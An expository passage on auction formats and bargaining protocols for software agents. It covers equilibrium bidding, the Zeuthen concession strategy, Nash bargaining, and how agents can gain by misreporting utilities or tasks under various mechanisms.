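In the equilibrium above, the agent with the highest value wins because all the agents shade by the same rule. When their values come from different distributions, they shade by different rules, and the agent with the highest value can lose. Suppose only two agents want the hour. The forecaster's value lies between $0 and $100, a drug company's lies between $0 and $200, and both agents know this. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives the equilibrium bids for ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to 2. If we scale up its formulas, the forecaster bids about $55 when its value is $90, and the drug company bids about $49 when its value is $120. The forecaster wins, and $30 of value is lost.

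Against an equally strong rival, the forecaster would have bid $45 and the drug company $60, half their values. The forecaster bids closer to its value because its rival is probably stronger, while the drug company bids further below its value because it expects weak competition. In an English or Vickrey auction, the drug company would have won the hour for $90.

The seller may still prefer the less efficient format, because with these two ranges the first-price auction earns about $46 on average and the Vickrey auction about $42. Vickrey analysed a sale in which one bidder's value lies between $0 and $100 and the other's is fixed and known to both. In that sale, the Dutch auction earns more if the fixed value is above roughly $43, and the Vickrey auction earns more if it is below.

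Roughgarden and colleagues also show, without solving for the equilibrium, that the waste is limited. The agent with the highest value, v, could always bid v/2. It would then either win and gain v/2, or lose because the price is above v/2. In equilibrium it does at least as well on average, so its gain plus the price averages at least v/2. The total value an auction creates is the bidders' gains plus the price, so on average the auction achieves at least half of the possible value. A sharper version of the argument raises this bound to 63%, and *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (2022) raises it to about 86%. These bounds are worst cases over all possible distributions, and they assume that every agent plays its equilibrium strategy.

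### Risk aversion

A risk-averse agent prefers a sure gain to a gamble with the same average payoff. This does not affect its bids in an English or Vickrey auction. In a first-price auction, however, a slightly higher bid gives up a little profit for a better chance of winning, so a risk-averse agent bids higher than a risk-neutral one.

Suppose each of the three agents values a gain at its square root, so that a sure $25 is as good as an even chance of $100. Each agent now maximises √(v − b) × b². Squaring this gives (v − b) × b⁴, which is what a risk-neutral agent with four rivals would maximise, so it bids four-fifths of its value. The bids on the cluster rise to $32, $52 and $72. The average price rises from $50 to $60 in the Dutch and first-price auctions, and stays at $50 in the other two.

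Risk-averse buyers pay less on average under Vickrey rules, but they face a more uncertain price, so they aren't necessarily better off. Klemperer reports that for some kinds of risk aversion the two effects cancel out exactly. How much of this applies to software agents depends on their owners. A firm whose agent buys thousands of cheap computing hours has little reason to care about the risk in any one of them, but a firm that needs one particular hour has reason to care.

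Spending limits also break the equivalence. If the forecaster can spend only $50, it bids $50 under Vickrey rules and loses to the studio's $65. In a first-price auction, it would bid $60 without the limit, but its $50 bid still beats the studio's $43. Limits constrain bids less often when agents bid below their value, so Klemperer concludes that first-price auctions are more profitable for the seller when bidders have spending limits.

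### Why use a falling price among software agents?

A Dutch auction can end with a single message from a bidder. The forecaster accepts at $60, and the studio and the lab send nothing, whereas a sealed-bid auction needs three bids and a deadline. The operator still has to announce 41 prices if it goes from $100 to $60 in steps of $1, but it can broadcast each one to all the agents at once.

The Dutch format is also fast when there is a lot to sell. Rasmusen cites an Ontario tobacco market that sold 2.5 million pounds a day on a clock that fell a quarter of a cent at a time, which required very fast reflexes from bidders. For software agents, connection speed matters instead. If the clock falls by $2 a second and an agent's messages take half a second to arrive, the agent has to accept while the price is still $1 above its target or risk losing the hour to a rival with a faster connection.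 An agent can avoid this race by giving the operator its price in advance, but that is the same as submitting a sealed bid.

A Dutch auction hides losing bids even from the operator. In a first-price auction, the operator sees the studio's $43 bid and the lab's $27 bid, but in a Dutch auction it learns only that neither would bid $60. The winner has less privacy, because an operator that assumes equilibrium play can multiply the forecaster's $60 bid by 1.5 to recover its value.

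A falling price also helps when an agent must pay to find out what the item is worth. Suppose the studio's agent needs a $5 test run to learn the value of the hour. In a sealed-bid auction, it has to decide whether to spend the $5 without knowing if it has any chance of winning. In a Dutch auction, it can wait until the price is low enough to justify the test, and it saves the money if the forecaster accepts first. The other agents' silence is useful here because it means the hour is still available. *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (2016) proves that with such costs the Dutch auction keeps the welfare properties of an ordinary first-price auction, including full efficiency in symmetric equilibria when the bidders are alike and their information is independent.

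Vickrey suggested a modification that keeps the falling clock but removes the reason to shade. The first agent to press its button gets the item, but the clock keeps running, with no sign that anyone has pressed, until a second agent presses. The winner pays the price at that moment. The forecaster would press at $90 and pay $65, the price when the studio pressed. This is equivalent to a Vickrey auction, so each agent can press at its true value without knowing anything about the others. It takes two messages instead of one, and the apparatus has to record who pressed first. On average the clock would run as long as in an ordinary Dutch auction, because of revenue equivalence.

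## The Zeuthen strategy: how it decides who concedes

The two couriers both want the southern route, which saves 10 km, while the northern route saves 6 km. They must settle this by exchanging offers, and each must decide when to hold firm and when to concede. The monotonic concession protocol leaves that decision to the agents, and the Zeuthen strategy is one way to make it.

### The protocol, round by round

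Before the talks begin, both agents know which deals are possible and what each deal is worth to either of them. The list leaves out any deal that would make one side worse off than failure. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, who introduced the protocol for software agents, also leave out every deal that is not Pareto optimal. The talks then run as follows:

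1. Both agents propose a deal at the same moment. In the first round, each can propose whatever it likes.
2. Each agent compares the other's proposal with its own. If only one of them finds the other's proposal at least as good for itself as its own, that proposal becomes the deal. If both do, they flip a coin to choose between the two proposals.
3. If neither does, a new round begins. Each agent either concedes, by proposing a deal that is strictly better for the other side than its last proposal was, or repeats its last proposal.
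4. If both repeat themselves in the same round, the talks fail and both get the conflict deal. Otherwise they return to step 2.

Each courier opens by asking the other to do all the driving. Suppose both then concede, and each offers to share the work if it gets the southern route. If both concede again, each offers to take the northern route and prefers the other's offer to its own. They then toss a coin to decide who gets the southern route.

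In the 1989 rules, when each agent prefers the other's proposal, the proposal with the larger product of utilities wins, and a coin flip only breaks ties. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) uses a coin flip whenever each agent prefers the other's proposal. The difference has no effect when both agents use the Zeuthen strategy, because the two products are always equal when this case arises.

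An agent cannot take back a concession, but it can stand still for as many rounds as it likes, provided the other keeps moving. Checking that the other side really has conceded is easy, because an agent only has to look at what the new offer is worth to itself. Making a concession is harder, since the agent has to know what the other side would regard as better. Endriss remarks that game theorists usually take this knowledge for granted, and that the assumption does not always suit software agents. (An agent may also lie about what its deals are worth, a problem for the next section.)

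If the set of deals is finite, the talks always end. Every concession raises what the other agent would get, so an agent never repeats an offer it has abandoned and eventually runs out of new ones. With four deals, each agent can concede at most three times, so the two can concede at most six times in total. Every round after the first either contains a concession or ends the talks, so there can be at most eight rounds. With infinitely many deals, the talks could go on forever. For example, two agents dividing a dollar into arbitrarily small parts could concede half a cent, then a quarter of a cent, then an eighth, and so on without ever reaching agreement.

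Endriss adds that this proof covers only the protocol, not the programs that use it. An agent whose reasoning never finishes will stall the negotiation indefinitely, so he suggests a deadline after which silence counts as a refusal to concede.

Recent research on automated negotiation has mostly moved away from the Zeuthen strategy. According to Mohammad's *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, it concentrates on strategies for the alternating offers protocol, in which agents take turns making offers, and on mechanisms that need a trusted third party.

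### Willingness to risk conflict

The protocol on its own permits almost any division of the gains. The University of Freiburg's *Spieltheorie in Multiagentensystemen*, lecture notes on game theory for multi-agent systems, gives an example in which two agents must each run the same five errands, and one trip per errand would serve both. If agent 1 demands to do none of them and never concedes, while agent 2 concedes one errand at a time, agent 2 ends up running all five. This outcome is unsatisfying, but it is an equilibrium because neither agent can gain by changing its own strategy. Zeuthen's idea was that the agent with more to lose from a breakdown in negotiations should make the next concession.

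Let x₁ and x₂ be the latest offers of agent 1 and agent 2, and let u₁ be agent 1's utility. If the conflict deal is worth zero, agent 1's willingness to risk conflict is

Z₁ = (u₁(x₁) − u₁(x₂)) / u₁(x₁).

The numerator is what agent 1 loses by accepting the other side's offer instead of getting its own. The denominator is what it loses if the talks fail. When the other side offers it nothing, Z is 1, because accepting is then as bad for it as failure. As the other side's offer gets closer to its own, Z falls towards 0, because agent 1 would lose little by accepting but still a lot if the talks failed. If an agent's own offer is worth nothing to it, Z is 1 by definition. Agent 2's Z uses the same formula with the roles swapped.

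The units cancel in this fraction, so agent 1 can measure utility in dollars and agent 2 in kilometres. The name is a little misleading because Z does not depend on an agent's temperament. Two programs with the same utilities and the same offers on the table have the same Z, even if one was written to bargain more boldly.

An agent that uses the Zeuthen strategy follows three rules:

- It opens with the deal it likes best.
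- It concedes if its Z is lower than the other agent's, or equal to it.
- When it concedes, it gives away just enough to make the other agent's Z the lower one, so that the other side has to move next.

(The University of Freiburg notes state the last rule slightly more loosely and accept a concession that only makes the two values equal.)

### Four contracts

Two firms want to share a warehouse, and their agents can choose from four contracts. Contract a would save agent 1's firm $10,000 a year and agent 2's firm $2,000, written as (10, 2) in thousands. Contract b is worth (8, 5), c is worth (5, 7) and d is worth (2, 8). Without a contract, neither firm saves anything.

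| Round | Agent 1 offers | Agent 2 offers | Z₁ | Z₂ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a (10, 2) | d (2, 8) | 8/10 = 0.80 | 6/8 = 0.75 | agent 2 concedes |
| 2 | a (10, 2) | c (5, 7) | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/7 = 0.71 | agent 1 concedes |
| 3 | b (8, 5) | c (5, 7) | 3/8 = 0.38 | 2/7 = 0.29 | agent 2 concedes |
| 4 | b (8, 5) | b (8, 5) | 0 | 0 | agreement on b |

In round 1, agent 1 would lose eight of the ten it is asking for by accepting d, and agent 2 would lose six of its eight by accepting a. Agent 2's Z is slightly lower, so it concedes. Contract c is the smallest concession it can make, and it is enough because it lowers agent 1's Z to 0.50. If there had been a fifth contract worth (2.4, 7.9), agent 2 would have skipped it, because offering it would have left agent 1's Z at 0.76 and agent 2's just below 0.75, and agent 2 would have had to concede again immediately.

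In round 3, agent 2 has to concede again and can only offer b or a. Offering b does not force another move from agent 1, but none is needed because agent 1 is already proposing b. The agents agree on b, and the negotiation ends.

An agent that follows these rules does not give in to one that refuses to move. If agent 2 had repeated d in round 2, agent 1, which had the higher Z, would have repeated a. The talks would have failed, and agent 1's firm would have lost even the 2 it could have had from d.

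### Why the talks end at the highest product

Multiplying the two utilities of each contract gives its Nash product, which is 20 for a, 40 for b, 35 for c and 16 for d. In each round of the table, the agent whose offer had the lower product conceded: 16 against 20, then 20 against 35, then 35 against 40. This follows from the formula. Since Z₁ equals 1 − u₁(x₂)/u₁(x₁) and Z₂ equals 1 − u₂(x₁)/u₂(x₂), Z₁ is lower than or equal to Z₂ exactly when

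u₁(x₂)/u₁(x₁) ≥ u₂(x₁)/u₂(x₂).

Multiplying both sides by u₁(x₁) × u₂(x₂) gives

u₁(x₂) × u₂(x₂) ≥ u₁(x₁) × u₂(x₁).

The left side is the product for agent 2's offer, and the right side is the product for agent 1's. Agent 1 therefore concedes exactly when its own offer's product is less than or equal to agent 2's.

This settles who concedes, but it doesn't quite prove that the talks end at the highest product, since an agent might concede past it. The University of Freiburg notes supply the missing step, which is easy to see with the warehouse contracts, all of which are Pareto optimal. Agent 1 starts at its favourite contract, which is either b or one it prefers to b. Whenever it has to concede, moving to b would be enough, because no other offer has a product as high. Since agent 1 concedes as little as it can, it never goes past b. For the same reason, agent 2 never goes past b from its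 own side. An agent that has reached b stays there until the other arrives. The talks cannot fail on the way, because the agent with the lower product always moves, and they cannot end early, because each agent prefers its own offer until both are at b.

If several deals tie for the highest product, the talks end at one of them. The couriers' two sensible splits, worth (10, 6) and (6, 10), both have a product of 60, which is why they need the coin. (In a tie like this, an agent can gain by standing still at the last step, and the next section deals with that weakness.)

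The winning deal is Pareto optimal, because any deal that was better for one agent and no worse for the other would have a higher product. But it does not have to be efficient. If contract a saved agent 1's firm 14 instead of 10, the two firms together would save 16 under a and only 13 under b. The agents would still settle on b, because a's product would be 28, which is lower than b's.

### The Nash bargaining solution

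Economists call the deal with the highest product the Nash bargaining solution. Twenty years after the English edition of Zeuthen's book, Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, approached the question without any exchange of offers. He started from a few general assumptions about how one person and a pair of people behave, and asked which settlement they imply. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) lists his conditions as four axioms:

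- Changing the units or the zero point in which an agent measures its utility does not change the deal.
- If the two agents are in interchangeable positions, they do equally well.
- The deal is Pareto optimal.
- Removing a deal that the agents would not have chosen anyway changes nothing. If contract d vanished from the list, the firms should still choose b.

Only the deal with the highest product satisfies all four. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that Nash's theory assumes any point between two deals is also a deal. Software agents often have only a handful of possible deals, so ties like the couriers' can occur.

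Nash measures each agent's gains from the conflict deal, so an agent with a better fallback gets a better deal. Suppose agent 2's firm could save 4 by renting space elsewhere. Contract a would drop out, and agent 2's gains from b, c and d would be 1, 3 and 4. The products of the two agents' gains would be 8, 15 and 8, so the agents would settle on c.

The axioms describe where a negotiation should end but not how the two parties would get there. *Bargaining via Weber's law* treats this as the drawback of the axiomatic approach, and Zeuthen's step-by-step concessions as a way to supply the missing process.

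### Harsanyi's derivation

Zeuthen's justification for his rule was intuitive. Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, derived it from more basic premises. Endriss gives four:

- **Symmetry.** Both agents follow the same strategy.
- **Perfect information.** Each agent correctly estimates the probability that the other will definitely reject a given offer.
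- **Monotonicity.** An agent that would lose more by accepting the other's offer is at least as likely to refuse it.
- **Expected-utility maximisation.** An agent concedes exactly when this gives it a higher average utility than refusing.

Harsanyi pictures a single round in which each agent either takes or rejects the other's offer. Let p₂ be the probability that agent 2 rejects agent 1's offer, and p₁ the probability that agent 1 rejects agent 2's. If agent 1 holds out, it gets u₁(x₁) with probability 1 − p₂ and otherwise nothing. If it accepts, it gets u₁(x₂) for certain. It should therefore accept when

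u₁(x₂) > (1 − p₂) × u₁(x₁),

which rearranges to Z₁ < p₂. Zeuthen's ratio turns out to be the highest risk of refusal that an agent can afford to run. In round 1 of the warehouse talks, holding out for a gives agent 1 an average of 10 × (1 − p₂), against a certain 2 from d. It should hold out unless the chance that agent 2 refuses is above 80%. Agent 2's limit is 75%.

Each agent's best choice depends on the other's, and in three combinations neither agent would gain by changing its choice alone. In two of them, one agent concedes and the other refuses. In the third, both choose at random, with agent 1 refusing with probability Z₂ and agent 2 with probability Z₁, which leaves each indifferent between conceding and refusing. Expected utility alone does not determine which of the three occurs.

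Symmetry rules out the gamble when the agents' Z values differ. An agent's choice can depend only on its own Z and the risk it faces. If both agents had a Z of 0.8, they would have to behave alike, which only the gamble allows, with each refusing 80% of the time. An agent with a Z of 0.8 that faces an 80% risk must therefore refuse 80% of the time. In the warehouse talks, the gamble would put agent 1 in this position but have it refuse 75% of the time, and one strategy cannot prescribe both rates.

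Monotonicity determines who concedes. Suppose agent 2, with its Z of 0.75, were certain to refuse. If its loss from accepting grew until its Z was 0.8, it would still have to be certain to refuse. But the two agents' values would then be equal, and two agents with a Z of 0.8 each refuse only 80% of the time. This contradiction means agent 2 must concede. In an exact tie, the argument still leaves both agents randomizing between refusing and conceding. The rule that both concede in a tie needs an extra version of the utility premise that covers simultaneous concessions.

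Endriss raises a doubt about one step. The calculation treats u₁(x₂) as certain once agent 1 accepts, but agent 2 might accept agent 1's offer at the same moment, and then a coin flip would decide. Accepting is worth u₁(x₂) if agent 2 refuses, but if agent 2 accepts too, it is worth the average of u₁(x₁) and u₁(x₂). He answers that the more complex assumption leads to the same rule. With this correction, agent 1's limit becomes

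(u₁(x₁) − u₁(x₂)) / (u₁(x₁) + u₁(x₂)).

In the warehouse talks, the correction lowers the limits from 80% and 75% to 67% and 60%, and agent 2 still has the lower one. The corrected limit equals Z/(2 − Z), which always rises with Z, so the correction never changes who concedes.

### How much the premises assume

Symmetry is the hardest premise to defend for agents with different owners. Harsanyi assumes that the parties "follow identical (symmetric) rules of behaviour", either because they share the same principles of rational conduct or because the same psychological laws govern them. Two programmers working separately have no such reason to write the same program, unless their employers have agreed on it at something like Zlotkin and Rosenschein's standards meeting.

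Schelling (1958), in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, argues that assuming strict symmetry removes the bargaining a theory is meant to explain. Suppose two people can divide a sum if they agree before a bell rings at midnight. There is a last moment at which either can still change an offer, and by symmetry it is the same moment for both. Each therefore makes a final offer while guessing what the other will offer. If the outcome of that guessing game is predictable and wastes nothing, the players have no reason to arrive before 11:59. Tactics such as speaking first also disappear, because both players always speak at the same time. Schelling wanted a theory that allows for both symmetry and asymmetry. According to Innocenti (2008), in *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*, later theorists fully developed only Harsanyi's side of this debate.

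The monotonic concession protocol has no fixed deadline, and the collapse Schelling describes does not occur in the warehouse talks, where only one agent at a time has a reason to concede. In the couriers' last round, however, each agent chooses without knowing the other's choice.

Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, raises a different objection, to how Zeuthen's bargainers decide within a single round. He complains that they "almost perversely ignore" earlier offers and consider no outcome except total capitulation. In round 1 of the warehouse talks, for example, agent 2 decides to concede by comparing the 8 it would get under d with the 2 it would get by accepting a. It then moves to c, worth 7, and finally settles for b, worth 5, though its decision to concede took neither into account.

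This seems to be the more damaging criticism, because it means Harsanyi's argument doesn't support the strategy it is supposed to justify. It weakens the claim that a rational agent looking several rounds ahead would choose the strategy's rules. The theorem about the highest product is unaffected, since it only describes what happens when both agents follow those rules.

### Outside options and confidence

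Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, revise the model to address objections of this kind. (Hicks is the economist John Hicks, whose theory of bargaining Harsanyi discussed alongside Zeuthen's.) They find two oddities in the standard version. First, each party fears that the other will quit but never considers quitting itself. Second, a party that changes its offer expects the other either to accept it or to walk out, although in practice the bargaining would continue.

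In their setting, a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a price. If failure were always the worst outcome for both, neither would ever quit, and there would be no risk of breakdown to drive the model. They therefore assume that either side may get a better offer from someone else during the talks. The probability of a breakdown is then the chance that the other side gets such an offer, which depends on the market rather than on either side's resolve.

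They also drop the assumption that every offer is final. Each party expects that, unless talks break down, the agreement will fall somewhere between the two current offers. Its confidence γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how close to its own offer it expects to finish. Its expected utility is therefore γ times its utility from its own offer plus (1 − γ) times its utility from the other side's offer. This expected utility replaces u₁(x₁) in the formula for Z, and the standard model is the case where γ = 1 for both parties.

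Confidence can change the result of the warehouse talks. Suppose agent 1's confidence is 0.4 and agent 2's is 0.8. The talks still reach the point where agent 1 offers b and agent 2 offers c. Agent 1 expects 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2, so the highest risk it can accept is (6.2 − 5)/6.2, or 19%. Agent 2 expects 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6, so its limit is 24%. Agent 1 has the lower limit, so it concedes and the firms sign c. In the standard model, agent 2 conceded at this point.

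Dias and Vetschera prove that the outcome depends only on the ratio of the two parties' confidence levels. If the levels are equal, the talks converge to the Nash solution, even when both parties are rather pessimistic. If they differ, the talks converge to a weighted version of it, in which each utility is raised to a power before the utilities are multiplied, and the more confident party does better.

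These results require concave utilities, meaning that each extra dollar is worth no more to a party than the one before. Without that condition, their simulations gave no clear prediction. Even in the standard model, the product may have several peaks without concavity, and parties that look only at prices near their current offers can get stuck on a low one. Agents that search a whole list of deals, as Zlotkin and Rosenschein's do, can move to a higher peak.

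Caution has much the same effect as low confidence. Suppose agent 1's firm values its savings at their square root, like the risk-averse bidders in the first-price auction. The product for b is then 14.1 and the product for c is 15.7, so the firms again sign c, and agent 1's firm saves 5 instead of 8. An owner can change its agent's confidence more easily than its firm's dislike of risk, because confidence is a number in the agent's program. A higher number brings a better deal, so each owner has a reason to set it as high as possible. If both do so, their levels are equal and the result is again the ordinary Nash solution.

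## Where the Zeuthen strategy stops working

If two agents both follow Zeuthen's rules and know each other's utilities, they end at the deal with the highest Nash product. These conditions may not hold when different owners build the agents. One agent may gain by breaking the rules, misstate what a deal is worth to it, or bring in a third party.

### A tie at the last step

Suppose two agents have narrowed their negotiation to two deals. Agent 1 offers (3, 2), which is worth 3 to itself and 2 to agent 2, and agent 2 offers (2, 3). Each would lose a third of its own offer's value by accepting the other's, so their Z values are equal and both must concede under the rules. Each then proposes the deal the other had offered, a coin flip picks one of the two deals, and each agent gets 2.5 on average.

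If agent 1 knows that agent 2 will concede, it can repeat its offer and get 3 for certain. Agent 2 can reason the same way, and if neither concedes, the negotiation fails.

| | Agent 2 concedes | Agent 2 stands still |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 concedes** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 3 |
| **Agent 1 stands still** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is the game of Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one agent yields and the other doesn't, and neither equilibrium wastes anything. But the agents would need a convention about who yields, such as having the agent with the lower serial number yield. The University of Freiburg notes rule this out because the protocol should treat both agents alike.

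In the remaining equilibrium, each agent chooses at random whether to concede. Let p be the probability that agent 2 concedes. Agent 1 then gets 2.5p + 2(1 − p) on average by conceding and 3p by standing still. The two are equal when p = 0.8, and either choice then gives agent 1 an average of 2.4. If both agents concede 80% of the time, neither can gain by changing its probability of conceding. Both stand still in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, which lowers each agent's average from 2.5 to 2.4.

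Zlotkin and Rosenschein add this gamble to Zeuthen's rules, for last-step ties only, and call the result the extended Zeuthen strategy. The original strategy is efficient but not in equilibrium, so each owner has a reason to rewrite its agent. The extended strategy is in equilibrium, which removes that reason, but under it two agents who know everything about each other sometimes fail to reach a deal that both want.

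The loss depends on how unevenly the two deals split the gains. If the better deal is worth h to an agent and the worse one l, each agent concedes with probability 2l/(h + l) and gets 2hl/(h + l) on average. For the two couriers, whose splits are worth 10 and 6, each concedes 75% of the time, about 6% of talks fail, and each courier saves an average of 7.5 km instead of 8.

The formula gives a much worse result in the example that Zlotkin and Rosenschein use to show the instability. Two postmen each have a letter for the same address, so one of them can deliver both while the other stays at the post office. If the round trip is 2 km, the deals are worth (2, 0) and (0, 2). Plain Zeuthen gives each postman 1 on average. Under the extended strategy, the probability of conceding is zero, so both make the walk and neither gains anything.

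The weakness is confined to ties. The University of Freiburg notes cover the other departures from the extended strategy: refusing to concede when an agent's Z is lower, conceding when it need not, and conceding too much or too little. None of these benefits an agent whose opponent follows the strategy. The problem doesn't arise with the four warehouse contracts, because a single contract has the highest product, but it does arise whenever two agents have identical workloads and no deal splits the work evenly, which is not rare among software agents.

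### An opponent that never concedes

These proofs assume the other side follows the strategy too. Suppose agent 2 in the warehouse talks opens with contract c, worth (5, 7), and its programmer has designed it never to concede. Agent 1 concedes once, from a to b, as it did before. The rules then require agent 2 to concede, but it doesn't, so the talks fail. Agent 1's firm misses out on the $5,000 a year it could have had from c.

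Against an opponent that refuses to concede, a Zeuthen player will concede as far as the deal with the highest product of utilities, but no further. If agent 2 had insisted on b, agent 1 would have agreed to b after one concession. Insisting on any other deal ends in conflict unless agent 1 likes that deal at least as well as its own offer.

The stubborn side loses too, since it could have had 5 from b. That should deter an owner who expects to meet a Zeuthen player from using a stubborn agent. But the Zeuthen player's owner would still have done better with an agent that took c. The Zeuthen strategy is at best a good reply to another Zeuthen player, whereas truthful bidding in a Vickrey auction is a best reply to any rival.

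### Other protocols

One repair keeps the rounds of concessions but widens the set of deals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein let the agents offer lotteries, which they call mixed deals. An even chance of (3, 2) and (2, 3) is worth 2.5 to each agent, and the product of those values is 6.25, compared with 6 for either deal alone. The agents then have a single best deal to converge on instead of two tied ones, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that the plain Zeuthen strategy is in equilibrium. Both agents have to trust the coin toss, and the loser has to carry out its part afterwards.

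A second repair drops the rounds. In the one-step protocol, each agent makes a single proposal, the one with the higher product of utilities wins, and a coin toss settles ties. An agent's best plan is to find the deals with the highest product and propose the one it likes most. With offers of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the coin toss gives each agent 2.5 on average, and conflict cannot occur. An agent also gains nothing by insisting on a deal with a lower product. In the warehouse case, if agent 2 proposes c and agent 1 proposes b, b wins by 40 to 35.

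The plan is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. If agent 1 knew that agent 2 would propose d, which has a product of only 16, agent 1 could propose a, which has a product of 20, and get 10 instead of 8.

The one-step protocol is stable, efficient and simpler than the older monotonic concession protocol. Endriss's reason for keeping the older one is that step-by-step concession directly models how people naturally negotiate. In his lecture slides, he also asks why anyone would accept the one-step protocol, which seems harder to answer. Owners who accept its rules have in effect agreed on the division before the talks start, so an owner that expects to do better by haggling has no reason to sign up.

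The third alternative penalizes delay. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a gain, which shrinks with each rejected offer. Suppose they are dividing $100 and lose 10% with every rejection. If whoever proposes can keep x, the other will accept 100 − x as long as this is at least 0.9x, which it could get by refusing and proposing next. The proposer therefore keeps about $52.63, and the other accepts $47.37 at once. A threat to hold out for more is not credible, because the player would lose more by waiting than it gained. As the loss per round approaches zero, the split approaches 50–50. A player that loses less from delay than the other gets a larger share.

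*Multiagent negotiation under time constraints* added the passage of time to a model of autonomous agents that share resources or tasks. Endriss cites an argument by Winoto and others that a buyer of perishable goods may do well to lower its offer as the goods lose value. The monotonic concession protocol forbids this because it only allows offers to improve.

### When only one side knows its utility

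All of these repairs still need each agent to know what deals are worth to the other, and in practice an agent would usually have to ask. The four warehouse contracts are worth (10, 2), (8, 5), (5, 7) and (2, 8), and honest Zeuthen players sign the second, b. Suppose agent 2 claims that b would save its firm 3 instead of 5.

The first round goes as before, and agent 2 concedes from d to c. Agent 1 must then concede from a. Offering b would leave its own Z at 0.38 and agent 2's apparent Z at 0.57, so agent 1 would have to concede again at once. It therefore goes straight to c. Agent 2's firm saves 7 instead of 5, agent 1's firm saves 5 instead of 8, and the total saving falls from 13 to 12. Agent 2 could have told a smaller lie, since claiming any saving below about 4.4 under b brings the product of the two agents' savings there below the 35 for c.

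Agent 1 cannot detect this, because the protocol only lets it check that each new offer is better for itself, and every offer agent 2 made was.

Agent 1's owner can have its agent lie too. If agent 1 claims that c is worth only 2 to its firm while agent 2 claims that b is worth only 2, the reported values give a the highest product. Agent 2's firm then saves 2, less than half of what it would have saved if both agents had been honest. Agent 2's lie therefore helps its firm only if agent 1 is honest. Agent 1's lie helps its firm only if agent 2 also lies, in which case the firm gets 10 instead of 5. If agent 2 is honest, the firms sign b whether or not agent 1 lies. Either side can have a reason to lie because the reports help determine which deal is chosen, whereas a bid in a Vickrey auction never affects the price the bidder pays.

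### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

The couriers are in a better position than the two firms, because their savings follow from the parcels they have to deliver and a map that both can read, but they can still lie about the parcels. Zlotkin and Rosenschein study such lies in what they call task-oriented domains, where each agent has a set of jobs, can always do them alone at a known cost, and may swap jobs with the other. The agents announce their jobs simultaneously, then bargain as if the announcements were true.

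Their standard example has two postmen, whom Endriss names Ann and Bob. Both have letters for one address 2 km down a street and another 1 km down a second street. Working alone, each would walk 6 km to deliver to both addresses and return. If they split the streets, the one who takes the long street saves 2 km and the other saves 4 km. A coin toss decides who takes which street, so each saves 3 km on average.

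Bob can improve on this by hiding his letter for the short street. He now appears to need only the 4 km trip down the long street, so taking that street would save him nothing. The only deal with a positive product sends Ann down the long street and Bob down the short one. Bob saves 4 km for certain and delivers the hidden letter while he is there. Similarly, a courier that hid its southern parcels would be sure to get the southern route.

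Bob could also invent a letter, called a phantom task, for an address 3 km beyond the real one on the short street. Ann would have to walk 8 km to deliver it and return, which is more than she would walk alone, so Bob must take that street. He walks 1 km, delivers the real letters and turns back. The lie is safe for Bob as long as Ann never has to carry the invented letter.

The result changes if the agents use a lottery to assign every job to one of them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this an all-or-nothing deal, and the agents set the odds so that both save the same on average. If Ann and Bob are honest, each has an even chance of walking all 6 km, and each still saves 3 km on average.

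If Bob hides his letter, he appears to need 4 km alone and has a one-in-three chance of doing everything. When Ann does the round instead, Bob still has to walk 2 km to deliver the hidden letter. His real average walk is 3.33 km, so he saves 2.67 km, less than he would have saved by telling the truth. If he invents the phantom letter, he appears to need 12 km alone and has a three-in-four chance of doing everything, so his real saving falls to 1.5 km. In the other quarter of cases, Ann asks him for a letter that does not exist, and he faces whatever penalty the designers have set.

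A decoy task is a false task that the agent can make real on demand. Bob, for example, could scribble a note and address it to the house he named. Lotteries cannot expose this lie, and on some maps it benefits the liar. In one example from Zlotkin and Rosenschein, the first agent's own round is 6 km, the second's is 4 km, and a single round for both is 7 km. Honest agents save 1.5 km each on average. The first agent then claims a letter for a house on its own route, which adds nothing to its solo trip but makes the combined round 9 km. This lowers its chance of having to do the combined round. Because it skips the false letter whenever it does that round, it saves 1.72 km on average, while the second agent saves 0.5 km.

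The lying agent doesn't need to know what the other agent has to deliver. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that when deals are all-or-nothing, in the broadest class of domains below, an agent that knows its own tasks take more work than the other's can construct a decoy task that may help it and will never hurt it.

Whether lying can pay depends on how costs combine:

- **Subadditive:** doing two sets of jobs together never costs more than doing them separately. This holds for postmen who must return to the post office. It fails if they may go home from their last address.
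- **Concave:** in addition, a new job never adds more to a larger set of jobs than to a smaller one inside it. Database queries with shared parts behave this way, as do postmen on a map without loops. The decoy example breaks the condition, since the false letter adds nothing to the first agent's own round but 2 km to the joint one.
- **Modular:** only exact overlap saves anything, so the combined cost is the sum of the two costs minus the cost of the shared jobs. An example is a set of faxes, where the only cost is one connection per destination.

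The table shows which lies in each class can benefit the agent telling them, assuming the agents use a stable mechanism that maximises the product of their utilities.

| Deals allowed | Subadditive | Concave | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed division of jobs | hidden, phantom, decoy | hidden, phantom, decoy | hidden |
| Any lottery over a division | hidden, decoy | hidden | hidden |
| All-or-nothing lottery | decoy | none | none |

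In subadditive domains, deals that use lotteries remove the incentive to declare phantom tasks only if the penalty for a discovered lie is heavy enough. Hiding tasks is the hardest kind of lie to prevent. Even in a modular domain with general lotteries, Zlotkin and Rosenschein find a case where hiding a letter raises an agent's average saving from 4 to 4.5.

The couriers' two routes form a modular domain, so an all-or-nothing lottery would give them no reason to lie. One courier would then drive all 16 km while the other stayed at the depot. Owners might accept that for a daily arrangement, but not for a single job that has to be finished by noon.

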